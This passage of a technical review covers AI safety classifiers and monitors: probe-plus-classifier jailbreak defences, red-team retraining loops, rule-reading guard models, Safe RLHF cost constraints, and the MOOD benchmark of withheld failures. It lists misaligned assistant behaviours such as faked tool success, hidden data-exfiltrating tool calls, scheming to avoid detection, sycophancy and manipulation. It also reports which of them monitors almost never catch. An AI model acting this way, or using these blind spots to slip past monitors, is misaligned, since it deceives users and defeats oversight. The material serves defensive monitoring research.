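where the sum covers all the tokens s in the exchange. The constant τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Suppose the averaged scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −3, −1 and 3. Their weights are 0.2%, 1.8% and 98%, so the low scores at the start hardly matter. If the exchange is actually harmless, the same weights make the mistaken score of 3 very costly. This suits a monitor that works during the reply, because one false alarm is enough to interrupt it.

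When the probe's score passes a threshold, a stronger classifier reads the exchange too. The final score is then

0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score.

The combination stopped more attacks than either part alone, probably because the parts tend to make different mistakes. The table compares the four designs, with the old design's cost set to 100.

| Design | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
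|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Testers of the final design found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The three newer designs together had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. This combined result is better evidence of an improvement than a comparison of any one newer design with the old one.

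The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, and puts the added computation at about 1%. But the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for their comparison. Most of the 87% drop therefore came from differences other than the new design, such as training data, thresholds or traffic.

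### Finding, labelling and retraining

Each successful attack can become a training example. A red-team filter is a classifier that developers improve with these examples. Testers provoke failures, people or another model label them, the developer retrains the classifier, and the testers attack the new version. Some of this work can be automated. For Anthropic's prototype, a language model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and wrote new ones.

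A written rule makes each discovery more useful, because the developer can add a category to the list and generate thousands of examples of it. The same process can reduce false alarms. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues took harmless topics that a classifier had wrongly blocked, added them to the permitted list and retrained the classifier. But the labels have to be accurate. The researchers left automated attacks out of the chemical-weapons version because the supposedly harmless examples generated with them were too close to the forbidden categories.

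The loop doesn't cover failures that testers never find. Suppose a system has 90 obvious weaknesses and 10 obscure ones, and each round of testing finds half of the remaining obvious ones but only 1% of the obscure ones. If the developer repairs everything the testers find, about 3 obvious weaknesses and 9 or 10 obscure ones will remain after five rounds, but the testers will then find very little. Anthropic's later tests uncovered two new classes of weakness in the old design, even though people had already spent thousands of hours attacking such classifiers.

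Repairs may not carry over to similar failures either. When Sharma and colleagues trained a language model itself to resist attacks that had succeeded, the improvement didn't reliably extend from ordinary text to computer code. Testers also concentrate on what the developer asks them to find, so a programme that pays them to extract answers about weapons is unlikely to reveal that an assistant falsely confirms dentist's appointments.

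### Guard models that read the rule

An ordinary guard model is never given the policy that people used to label its training examples. It has to infer the policy from those examples, so a new rule requires new examples and more training. Some newer guard models take the written rule as input and reason about whether a conversation breaks it. A developer who discovers false booking confirmations could write a rule against them and start using it the same day.

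*RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with about 7 billion parameters to do this, using roughly 10,000 labelled examples. The model reads a list of forbidden categories, reasons step by step and gives a verdict. Reinforcement learning rewards it for a correct verdict and for following the required format, but doesn't grade the reasoning.

The researchers tested RSafe on WildGuardTest, a collection of prompts that was not in its training data. They measured F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. With its original list of categories, RSafe scored 0.772, the same as Meta's Llama Guard. When the researchers gave it the test's own categories, its score rose to 0.823 without further training. On prompts designed to evade detection, its score rose from 0.668 to 0.717.

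This shows that a written rule can replace some retraining, but the researchers knew which categories the test would use. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on users being able to say what they want to forbid.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two larger models of this kind, which anyone can download. They follow the design of an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments. OpenAI recommends the approach when harms change quickly, the rules are subtle, or a developer has too few examples to train an ordinary classifier.

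The accompanying technical report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), describes a test in which the models applied several policies at once. The larger model got every policy right for 46.3% of the test cases, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for the internal tool. The scores look low partly because an error on any one policy fails the whole case. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 48% of the time.

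OpenAI has also found that ordinary classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still perform better. Examples near the boundary are therefore still needed even when a model can read the rule, at least where accuracy matters most. Reasoning about every conversation also takes a lot of computation. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal tool should examine, and even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computation in some product launches.

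### Training with a separate cost

Developers can also use examples from both sides of a rule to train the assistant itself. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presented an early method for this. Raters first marked each reply as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Raters agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

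The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful replies. The safety labels supply the zero point that comparisons lack. The training treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary reply that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of zero. For a reply with cost c, the model's probability that the reply is unsafe is then

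1 / (1 + e^(−c)).

A cost of 2 means an 88% chance that the reply is unsafe, and a cost of −2 means a 12% chance. The comparisons also matter, because they show which of two unsafe replies is worse. When Dai and colleagues used scores from a plain safety classifier instead, training reduced harm much less.

Ideally, no reply would ever have a cost above zero, but this is hard to guarantee for every possible reply. Safe RLHF therefore maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. It does this by giving each reply the score

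r − λc,

where r is the reward and λ is a multiplier that sets the price of each unit of cost. During training, λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) derives the ideal result for any value of λ. It has the same form as in ordinary RLHF. When β is 1, each reply's weight is its original probability multiplied by exp(r − λc).

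Suppose a user asks a dangerous question and the original model is equally likely to give full instructions, give general guidance or refuse. These responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and costs of 2, −1 and −2, respectively, and the average cost must not exceed 0.

| λ | Full instructions | General guidance | Refusal | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 1.08 |
| 0.45 | 36.8% | 52.2% | 11.1% | −0.01 |
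| 1 | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% | −0.97 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 49.8% | 49.8% | −1.49 |

With λ at 0, training optimizes only for helpfulness, and the average cost exceeds the limit. A λ of about 0.45 is just enough to meet it. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average cost never rises as λ increases, so a computer can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range. Here λ = 0.5 gives an average cost of −0.13, which meets the limit, and λ = 0.25 gives 0.50, which does not, so the right value lies between them.

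The example also shows a weakness of the method. At λ = 0.45 the model meets the limit but still gives full instructions 36.8% of the time, because the negative costs of the harmless replies offset the positive costs of the instructions. A stricter limit would make the instructions rarer but refusals more common. OpenAI's reward for safe completions, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, would give the full instructions no reward.

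Dai and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to the language model Alpaca-7B in three rounds. The share of harmful replies on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model and also trained it on the prompts that exposed weaknesses, so this red-teaming probably contributed to the result.

Dai and colleagues found clearer evidence for the adjustable multiplier in a separate comparison with seven fixed values from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. In the example above, a fixed value of 0.45 would have worked just as well, but a developer would have had to know it in advance.

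### Limits on more than the average

Later researchers have tried to make the limit more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee the trained model will meet the limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

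*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) argues against using an average at all where rare but severe harms matter. Its method compares the full distribution of costs with the original model's, and aims to make costs above any given level no more likely than before. In the example, the model with λ at 0.45 would fail this test because the chance of full instructions rises from 33.3% to 36.8%, even though the average cost is within the limit.

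Other successors try to reduce the training required. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF has to train a reward model, a cost model and the assistant, and proposes a method based on direct preference optimization instead. Chittepu and colleagues leave the assistant unchanged. They find λ from a small set of sample prompts, then choose the reply with the highest r − λc from several candidates. A developer can therefore change the limit without retraining the assistant, but if users' prompts differ from the samples, the average cost may exceed the limit.

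## Which set is easier to describe, the acceptable or the unacceptable?

The arguments for the four approaches differ first on which set is easier to describe. Cheng holds that errors are finite and people can check for them one at a time, whereas Ganguly and colleagues hold that safe prompts cluster together and harm is open-ended. If either side is right, developers who work from the simpler set will need fewer rules and examples and leave fewer gaps.

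### What Popper's argument supports

Cheng appeals to Popper's point that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, but that doesn't limit how many counterexamples there are. The claim "every whole number is even," for example, has infinitely many.

The argument also gives no general reason to prefer bad examples. A single good reply refutes "this assistant never gives an acceptable reply" just as decisively. "This list contains every kind of error" is also a general claim. One new kind of failure would refute it, and no number of familiar failures could prove it, so Popper's logic is a reason to doubt that the list is complete.

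Passing tests still provides some evidence. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 conversations at random from ordinary use and finds no failures. If the failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or more, the chance of finding none would be at most 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. But an assistant that fails once in 10,000 conversations would pass the same test about three times in four, and it would fail about 100 times a day if it had a million daily conversations. The estimate applies only to conversations like those in the sample.

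Cheng names four kinds of error: factual mistakes, safety violations, contradictions and departures from a requested format. Each kind can include any number of errors. A checker that has the right answer for the capital of Germany can reject every other city, and a program that checks whether a reply is a valid date needs a description of valid dates, not a list of everything else. In these categories the acceptable set has the shorter description, and the checker uses it to identify what is prohibited. Cheng proposes a list of banned behaviours only for safety violations, where it is hardest to know that the list is complete.

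### Boxes around good and bad points

Learning theory precisely answers part of this question for a learner that sees only acceptable examples and must never accept an unacceptable case. The learner may reject some acceptable cases, as long as these rejections become rare as it sees more examples. It is given a family of possible rules for which cases to accept, and can assume that one of the rules is correct.

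*Some Results on Learning* (Natarajan, 1989) proves that a reasonable number of examples is enough if and only if the family meets two conditions. The family can't be too large, in that the logarithm of the number of rules may grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the cases. It must also be closed under intersection, meaning that whenever two of its sets overlap, the overlap is in the family too.

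If two rules accept every example so far, either could be correct. The learner can therefore safely accept only their overlap, the cases that both accept. If no rule in the family accepts exactly those cases, the learner may have no safe choice that also accepts all the good examples.

Upright rectangles meet the second condition, because two of them overlap in another rectangle or not at all. Suppose a developer records how many times a booking assistant calls the calendar in each conversation and how many words are in its reply. Acceptable conversations have 1 to 6 calls and 10 to 80 words, but the developer doesn't know this. The acceptable examples have 2 calls and 20 words, 3 and 45, 4 and 30, and 5 and 60, so the smallest rectangle around them covers 2 to 5 calls and 20 to 60 words.

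The developer also has four bad examples. In two, the assistant got stuck in a loop (12 calls and 30 words; 15 calls and 50 words). In the other two, it rambled about other patients' appointments (3 calls and 200 words; 4 calls and 260 words). One box around all four would also contain good conversations, so the developer draws a separate tight box around each pair.

| New conversation | Calls | Words | Correct verdict | Box around good examples | Boxes around bad examples |
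|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary booking | 4 | 40 | Accept | Accepts | Accept |
| Difficult booking | 6 | 70 | Accept | Rejects | Accept |
| Another loop | 13 | 40 | Reject | Rejects | Reject |
| Confirmation without checking the calendar | 0 | 30 | Reject | Rejects | Accept |

The box around the good examples wrongly rejects the difficult booking but catches a failure that nobody had imagined. The boxes around the bad examples accept both, so they are right about the booking but miss the failure.

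The box around the good examples soon becomes accurate. If each measurement can take 100 values, there are about 25.5 million possible rectangles. By Natarajan's formula,

20 × (ln 25,502,500 + ln 20) ≈ 401

good examples give at least a 95% chance that the tightest box rejects no more than 5% of good cases from the same source.

Likewise, a learner that sees only unacceptable examples and must never reject an acceptable case needs the possible unacceptable sets to be closed under intersection. For example, if the unacceptable cases are exactly those inside one rectangle, the learner can safely reject everything in the smallest rectangle that contains its examples. Acceptable examples alone would not be enough here, because the learner could not tell whether a gap between them was the unacceptable rectangle or a coincidence.

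In the booking example, the two sets take equally long to describe, because an acceptable conversation respects four limits and an unacceptable one breaks at least one of them. But a few acceptable conversations give an estimate of all four limits, while unacceptable ones give no information about a limit until one of them breaks it. With 50 measurements there would be 100 limits, and the developer would need 100 kinds of failure to learn them from unacceptable conversations.

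### Learning a list of prohibitions

Something similar happens when the measurements are yes-or-no features. *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, by Kearns, Li and colleagues, describes a method for learning rules that require several conditions to all hold, such as "break none of these prohibitions." The method starts by banning every feature, then removes a ban whenever an acceptable example has that feature.

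Suppose the learner starts by banning insults, leaked passwords, false confirmations, prices and replies in Welsh. Prices soon appear in acceptable conversations, so it drops that ban. It keeps the bans on insults, leaked passwords and false confirmations, although it has never seen an example of any of them. It also keeps the ban on Welsh until it sees an acceptable reply in Welsh.

Kearns and colleagues report that no method can learn all such rules from unacceptable examples alone. A rejected reply shows that it broke at least one prohibition, but not which one. This is a difficulty for Cheng, whose growing list of prohibitions is a rule of this kind. Cheng's raters would supply the missing information by saying what is wrong with each reply, but only for prohibitions that some reply has already broken.

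The advantage reverses for a single, well-defined harm. A false booking confirmation, for example, requires both a failed calendar call and a reply that confirms the appointment. Here the unacceptable set requires several conditions to hold at once, and a learner can find them from bad examples alone by looking for what those examples share.

Learning from both acceptable and unacceptable examples can take far fewer examples than learning from acceptable ones alone. With only acceptable examples, doubling the number of features slightly more than doubles the number of examples that Kearns and colleagues prove sufficient. With both kinds, and when only a few features matter, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so each doubling adds about the same amount. This favours constraint classifiers, at least for short rules.

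These guarantees assume that the correct rule is in the family and that the features separate good cases from bad ones. A false confirmation with 3 calls and 40 words would fall inside the box around the good examples, because neither measurement shows whether the calls succeeded. Neural networks also don't generally draw the tightest boundary, so an anomaly detector can accept bad cases that a tight box would reject.

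### Lists of good and bad programs

People in computer security have argued about this for decades. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (Ranum, 2005), the firewall developer Marcus Ranum attacks what he calls "enumerating badness". His computer had about 30 legitimate programs, while a typical antivirus package listed more than 75,000 viruses and had to keep adding new ones. He thought it absurd to track the viruses when he could permit the 30 programs and block everything else.

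Ranum had tried both approaches. In 1994 he wrote a tool that searched a firewall's logs for known signs of trouble. He replaced it with one that discarded every entry he knew to be uninteresting and showed him the rest. The second tool revealed errors he would never have thought to look for.

Ranum also explains why people still use blocklists. They began when there were only about 15 well-known ways to break into a network, so listing them was practical. Later, companies sold ready-made lists by subscription, which saved customers the work of finding out what their own computers needed to run. Managers told him that their networks were too complicated for anyone to list every legitimate program. He replied that a chief technology officer ought to have some idea of what the company's technology is doing. Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a blog post that praises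 the essay, accepts blocklists for spot fixes but not as the main defence.

The managers' excuse is much stronger for a general-purpose AI assistant, because users invent new legitimate requests every day and the developer can't list them all. Ranum also compares the two sets by counting their entries, which is a poor measure of how hard each set is to describe. Thousands of viruses may use the same few tricks. And a permitted email program can send a leaked password, so even a complete list of permitted programs doesn't describe acceptable behaviour.

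Ranum is equally critical of finding and fixing security holes one at a time. If this made software secure, he argues, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs after ten years of fixes. A list of known errors can likewise grow for years without coming close to complete.

### The length of each list

Esponda, Forrest and Helman (2004) compare the two kinds of list mathematically in *A Formal Framework for Positive and Negative Detection Schemes*. They agree that the normal set is usually much smaller than the abnormal one. But each set is everything outside the other, so complete descriptions of the two contain the same information.

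Esponda and colleagues represent each event as a string of bits and examine it through a sliding window of r bits. A positive scheme lists the patterns that appear in normal strings at each position of the window, and flags any string with a pattern not on the list. A negative scheme lists the patterns that never appear in normal strings, and flags any string that contains one. They prove that the two schemes accept exactly the same strings. Both lists come from normal examples, so a developer can describe the abnormal set without having seen an attack.

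The lists can differ greatly in length. A window of 10 bits has 1,024 possible patterns. If the normal strings are random, the formulas give these averages for each position of the window:

| Normal strings | Patterns on the positive list | Patterns on the negative list |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 929 |
| 710 | 512 | 512 |
| 3,000 | 969 | 55 |

The lists are equally long when the number of normal strings is about 0.69 × 2^r. Beyond that, the negative list is shorter because normal activity is so varied that few patterns are missing from it. Real activity is more repetitive than random strings, so the positive list would usually stay shorter past that point. Another advantage of negative detectors is that a developer can spread them over many computers that don't communicate, because a match with any one detector is enough to flag a string.

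Neither list helps if the window is too narrow. Suppose a booking assistant has two normal sequences:

- It calls the calendar, gets a success message, thanks the user for waiting and confirms the appointment.
- It calls the calendar, gets an error, thanks the user for waiting and apologises.

A detector that checks two steps at a time will accept a conversation in which the assistant gets an error, thanks the user and confirms the appointment, because an error followed by thanks is normal and so is thanks followed by a confirmation. Esponda and colleagues call such undetectable cases holes. A three-step window would detect this one, but longer windows have many more possible patterns, and the developer would need more normal examples to cover them. In this case the length of the window matters more than which set the developer lists.

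### Positive and negative wording

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, studied a related question about the written principles used in constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges replies by such principles. With a positive principle, the model looks for the reply with more of something good, such as respect. With a negative one, it looks for the reply with less of something bad, such as aggression.

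The study used 185 principles and 1,800 conversations, each with two replies and a record of which one people preferred. The language model Llama-3-8B chose between the replies using one principle at a time, which gave 333,000 choices. On average, its choices matched people's preferences 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Positive principles had 27% higher odds of matching people's choices than negative ones (an odds ratio of 1.27). Kyrychenko and colleagues describe this as 27% more likely to match, but the increase in probability is smaller. If a negative principle matched 55% of the time, a comparable positive one would match about 61% of the time.

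However, the researchers didn't write each principle in both forms, so the difference may come from the principles' subject matter. Principles against giving financial advice and against posing as a medical authority were among the worst matches, at 51.3% each. A ban on financial advice doesn't help anyone choose between two bread recipes, however it is worded, while broad principles such as "choose the response that is more helpful" apply to nearly every conversation. The result therefore shows that the positive principles in this collection predicted preferences better, but not that positive wording was the reason.

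After training, the result seemed to reverse. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on 11,230 conversations using 58 of Anthropic's principles, then had it answer 300 test questions. For each principle, a separate copy of Llama-3-8B judged whether the trained model's reply or the original model's reply fitted the principle better. Eight of the ten principles on which the trained model did best were negative, and eight of the ten on which it did worst were positive.

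This is weak evidence that models follow negative principles better. Four of the eight successful negative principles are near-copies that warn against offending people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures. Across all 58 principles, the judge preferred the trained model's replies only 45.5% of the time, so by this measure training made the model slightly worse at following its constitution. The measure also records improvement over the original model rather than compliance itself, so the trained model has little room to win on a principle the original already followed.

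The judge looks unreliable. The trained model won 57.7% of comparisons when the principle was to choose the reply that is "most harmless, helpful, and honest", but only 33.7% when it was to choose "the most helpful, honest, and harmless" reply. The two principles mean the same thing, yet the difference between their win rates is more than half the difference between the highest and lowest win rates across all 58 principles.

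Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models may follow specific rules about actions more easily than abstract ideals. If so, a developer should make each principle concrete, whichever way it is worded. But their results don't fit this explanation neatly, because a fairly concrete request for a friendly reply was among the worst performers, at 25.7%.

The shorter constitution gives some evidence about how long a description needs to be. In a test of resistance to jailbreaks, the original model scored 0.447, the model trained with 58 principles scored 0.580 and the one trained with 15 scored 0.679. The model trained with 15 did slightly worse than the one trained with 58 in a test of misuse, scoring 0.688 compared with 0.700. Many of the 58 principles were apparently redundant, at least for these tests. The remaining 15 included both positive and negative principles.

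Neither finding shows whether models learn more from good or bad examples, because the training always paired a chosen reply with a rejected one, regardless of how the principle was worded.

### Narrow and open tasks

Which set is simpler depends on how much the system is supposed to do and on what is likely to change.

| Situation | Simpler set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task, stable use | Acceptable | The calendar commands that a booking assistant may send |
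| Narrow task, changing use | Acceptable, with regular updates | The same commands after the clinic adds video appointments |
| Open task, one specific and stable harm | Unacceptable | Help with making chemical weapons |
| Open task, new kinds of harm | Neither | Everything that a general assistant should not do |

New legitimate uses can make a description of the acceptable set out of date, as new kinds of failure can for the unacceptable set. Developers can usually keep up with new legitimate uses more easily. A clinic that adds video appointments knows it has done so and can update its list of acceptable uses the same day, but attackers won't tell the clinic about their new methods.

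For a general assistant, a ban on one specific harm is easier to describe than everything the assistant may do. The developer doesn't have to change a rule about chemical weapons when users take up a new hobby or write in a new style. But a short description of the forbidden set may not be enough to train a good classifier, so Anthropic paired its own rule with a long list of permitted subjects.

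When the task is open and the harms are unknown, developers can still write short, general rules, such as "do not deceive users". But such rules are short only because they leave whoever applies them to judge which cases they cover. A person or model still has to recognise that a polite message about a dentist's appointment is a deception.

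## Which signals catch failures that nobody anticipated?

However a developer describes acceptable or unacceptable behaviour, the signal still has to detect kinds of failure that it wasn't trained on. This is hard to test because if researchers know a failure well enough to collect examples, the companies that publish guard models have probably already trained on it. Researchers could search for failures that are new to everyone, but that would be a large project, and developers would soon train their next models on the results.

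Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by training their own monitors. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has a deliberately narrow training set that leaves out seven known kinds of failure, which stand in for failures that nobody has anticipated.

### Seven withheld failures

The training set contains about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers took prompts from a public collection, had a language model write replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had another model score the harm. The monitors then faced these failures:

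| Withheld failure | What the assistant does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request disguised by, for example, a cipher | 583 |
| Missing tools | Pretends to have a tool it lacks, or reports success after an error | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | Secretly takes another action, such as emailing the user's data to a stranger | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | Writes code with a security hole | 1,998 |
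| Scheming | Plans harm in its written reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user lavishly instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user into self-destructive behaviour | 1,499 |

To check that the failures were new, Feng and colleagues used an AI judge to look for each one in samples of the training data. The judge flagged six of the failures in at most 4% of conversations each, and controlling behaviour in 7.8%. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to the judge's mistakes.

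The guard models are built on language models from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, whose original training on general text probably included descriptions of many of these failures. Feng and colleagues argue that a guard model learns what to treat as unsafe mainly from its later training, so withholding the failures from that stage is still a fair test.

### Perplexity and the combined score

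Feng and colleagues start with an ordinary guard model trained on the labelled conversations, then add anomaly detectors. One measures the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from those for safe conversations. Another measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text.

To use perplexity, the researchers train a language model to predict safe conversations one token at a time. If it gives the N tokens of a new conversation the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

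exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A higher perplexity means the conversation is less like the safe ones.

The combined monitor adds the scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. An ordinary booking with a guard score of −3 and a Mahalanobis distance of 60 gets a combined score of 3 and passes. A more unusual conversation with a guard score of −2 and a distance of 95 gets 7.5, so the monitor flags it even though the guard model scores it as fairly safe.

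If λ is too large, the anomaly score outweighs the guard model's score, and the monitor misses familiar kinds of harmful conversation. The researchers therefore choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar failures. They don't use the withheld failures to choose it, since a developer facing an unanticipated failure would have no examples of it. They combine the two anomaly detectors by putting their scores on a common scale and averaging them.

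### What the monitors caught

The table shows recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B when they flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations.

| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
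| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven withheld | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report the average of all eight, which overstates how well the monitors catch new failures because it includes the familiar ones. The guard model catches nine in ten familiar failures but fewer than a third of the withheld ones. Adding both anomaly detectors raises recall on the withheld failures by about 8 percentage points.

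Anomaly detection can also make a monitor worse. Adding perplexity to a guard model lowered recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%. The monitor is allowed to flag only 1% of harmless conversations, so if the new score raises the threshold, the monitor will miss some failures that the guard model used to catch.

Other additions did less well. An ensemble that took the highest score from five guard models did slightly worse than a single guard model because the five tended to make the same mistakes. The researchers also gave a written set of principles to a model with only general instruction training and asked it to rate how well each conversation followed them. It caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, more than any other monitor based on Gemma 2 9B, but only 50.1% of familiar failures. It sometimes gave harmless conversations very poor ratings, so the researchers had to set a strict threshold.

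These results don't show that learning from normal behaviour alone works better than learning from harm. Feng and colleagues report perplexity and Mahalanobis distance only in combination with a guard model. The Mahalanobis detector also used activations from a guard model that had learned from unsafe examples. When it used activations from the original Gemma model instead, the average over all eight tests was at most 40.0%, barely above the guard model's 38.8%. The version using the guard model's activations did better, but it also flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili, a language missing from its training data.

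### The failures that got through

The guard model caught about 9 of the 1,458 conversations in the missing-tools set. Flagging 1% of them at random would have caught about 15, so the guard model rated these deceptions as slightly safer than ordinary harmless conversations. Across all six base models and every method, the best recall was 5.3% on missing tools and 3.7% on insecure code.

In one insecure-code example, a user asks for help with an app that records car repairs. The assistant writes a function that deletes a record by pasting unchecked input into a database command, so an attacker could add other commands. The code does what the user asked, and a careless programmer might write the same thing. A monitor would need to understand the security hole to flag it, and the training set contained no such code labelled unsafe.

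Feng and colleagues explain the weakness of perplexity by looking at individual tokens. Lavish flattery contains many surprising words, but a conversation with a wrong tool call may contain only a few, as when a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Suppose a conversation has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1/2. If 5 of them have a probability of 0.001 instead, the perplexity rises only from 2 to 2.7. If 60 have a probability of 0.1 instead, it rises to 5.3, even though each of those 60 is less surprising than each of the 5.

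Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness, which is that a guard model's activations can lose distinctions that don't help separate the safe and unsafe conversations in its training set. For example, if every function call in training succeeded, representing the difference between success and failure would not have helped. In a plot of activations from the largest Qwen guard model tested, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay near the same line, so their distance gave little extra information.

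Conversations about tools and insecure code were farther from the line, and adding the distance produced the largest relative gains on them. But a large relative gain can be a small absolute one when the starting point is near zero. For that model, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, so the monitor still missed nearly 97% of cases.

Even monitors built for a particular kind of deception can miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when it flagged 2% of neutral turns and only 18.9% when it flagged 1%.

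### Larger models

Larger guard models generally caught more of the withheld failures, but adding an anomaly detector often improved recall as much as a large increase in model size. The table shows average recall over the seven withheld failures.

| Base model | Guard model alone | With both anomaly detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% |
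| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% |

Feng and colleagues emphasise that the smallest Qwen model with anomaly detectors did slightly better than a guard model about 20 times its size. This doesn't hold for Gemma, where the smallest combined monitor did worse than the 9B guard model alone. The combined monitor also did worse at 27B than at 9B. The researchers suspect that the largest Gemma model needed different training settings.

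On the hardest cases, guard models of every size, used alone, caught less than 1% of the missing-tools conversations and none of the insecure code. Feng and colleagues expect the overall trend to continue in much larger models, but they tested only three sizes from each of two families, which is limited evidence.

### More kinds of failure in training

A commercial guard model learns from many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains, and this variety may teach it a general idea of harm. To test this, Feng and colleagues added some of the withheld failures to the training data and measured recall on the rest.

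A guard model may catch a new failure only because it resembles one in the training data. Training on hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, probably because both sets include unsafe conversations with function calls. To separate this effect from the benefit of variety, the researchers compared two setups for each failure. For the "union", they trained six guard models, each with one of the other failures added, and counted a case as caught if any of the six flagged it. For "all-but-one", they trained a single guard model with all six added. If the single model does better than the union, the gain comes from training on the failures together.

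| Failure held out (Gemma 2 9B) | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Variety clearly helped with scheming, where the single guard model beat the union for all six base models. It also helped with hidden tool calls, but made little difference to most other failures. On the largest Qwen model, the single guard model caught only 7.3% of missing-tools cases, while the union caught 27.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone.

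However, the comparison may understate the value of variety. Each of the six models in the union can flag a different 1% of harmless conversations, so together they might flag up to 6%, while the single model flags only 1%. So matching the union is a good result for the single model.

Training on a new kind of example can also make detection worse. Adding insecure code reduced recall on scheming from 37.1% to 30.7%. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem they call task interference. They tested guard models on 32,460 examples from 15 categories of harm and found that different threats need different boundaries, which are hard to fit into one model. Their system of specialised guard models did better, including on unfamiliar data.

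### Learning from other anomalies

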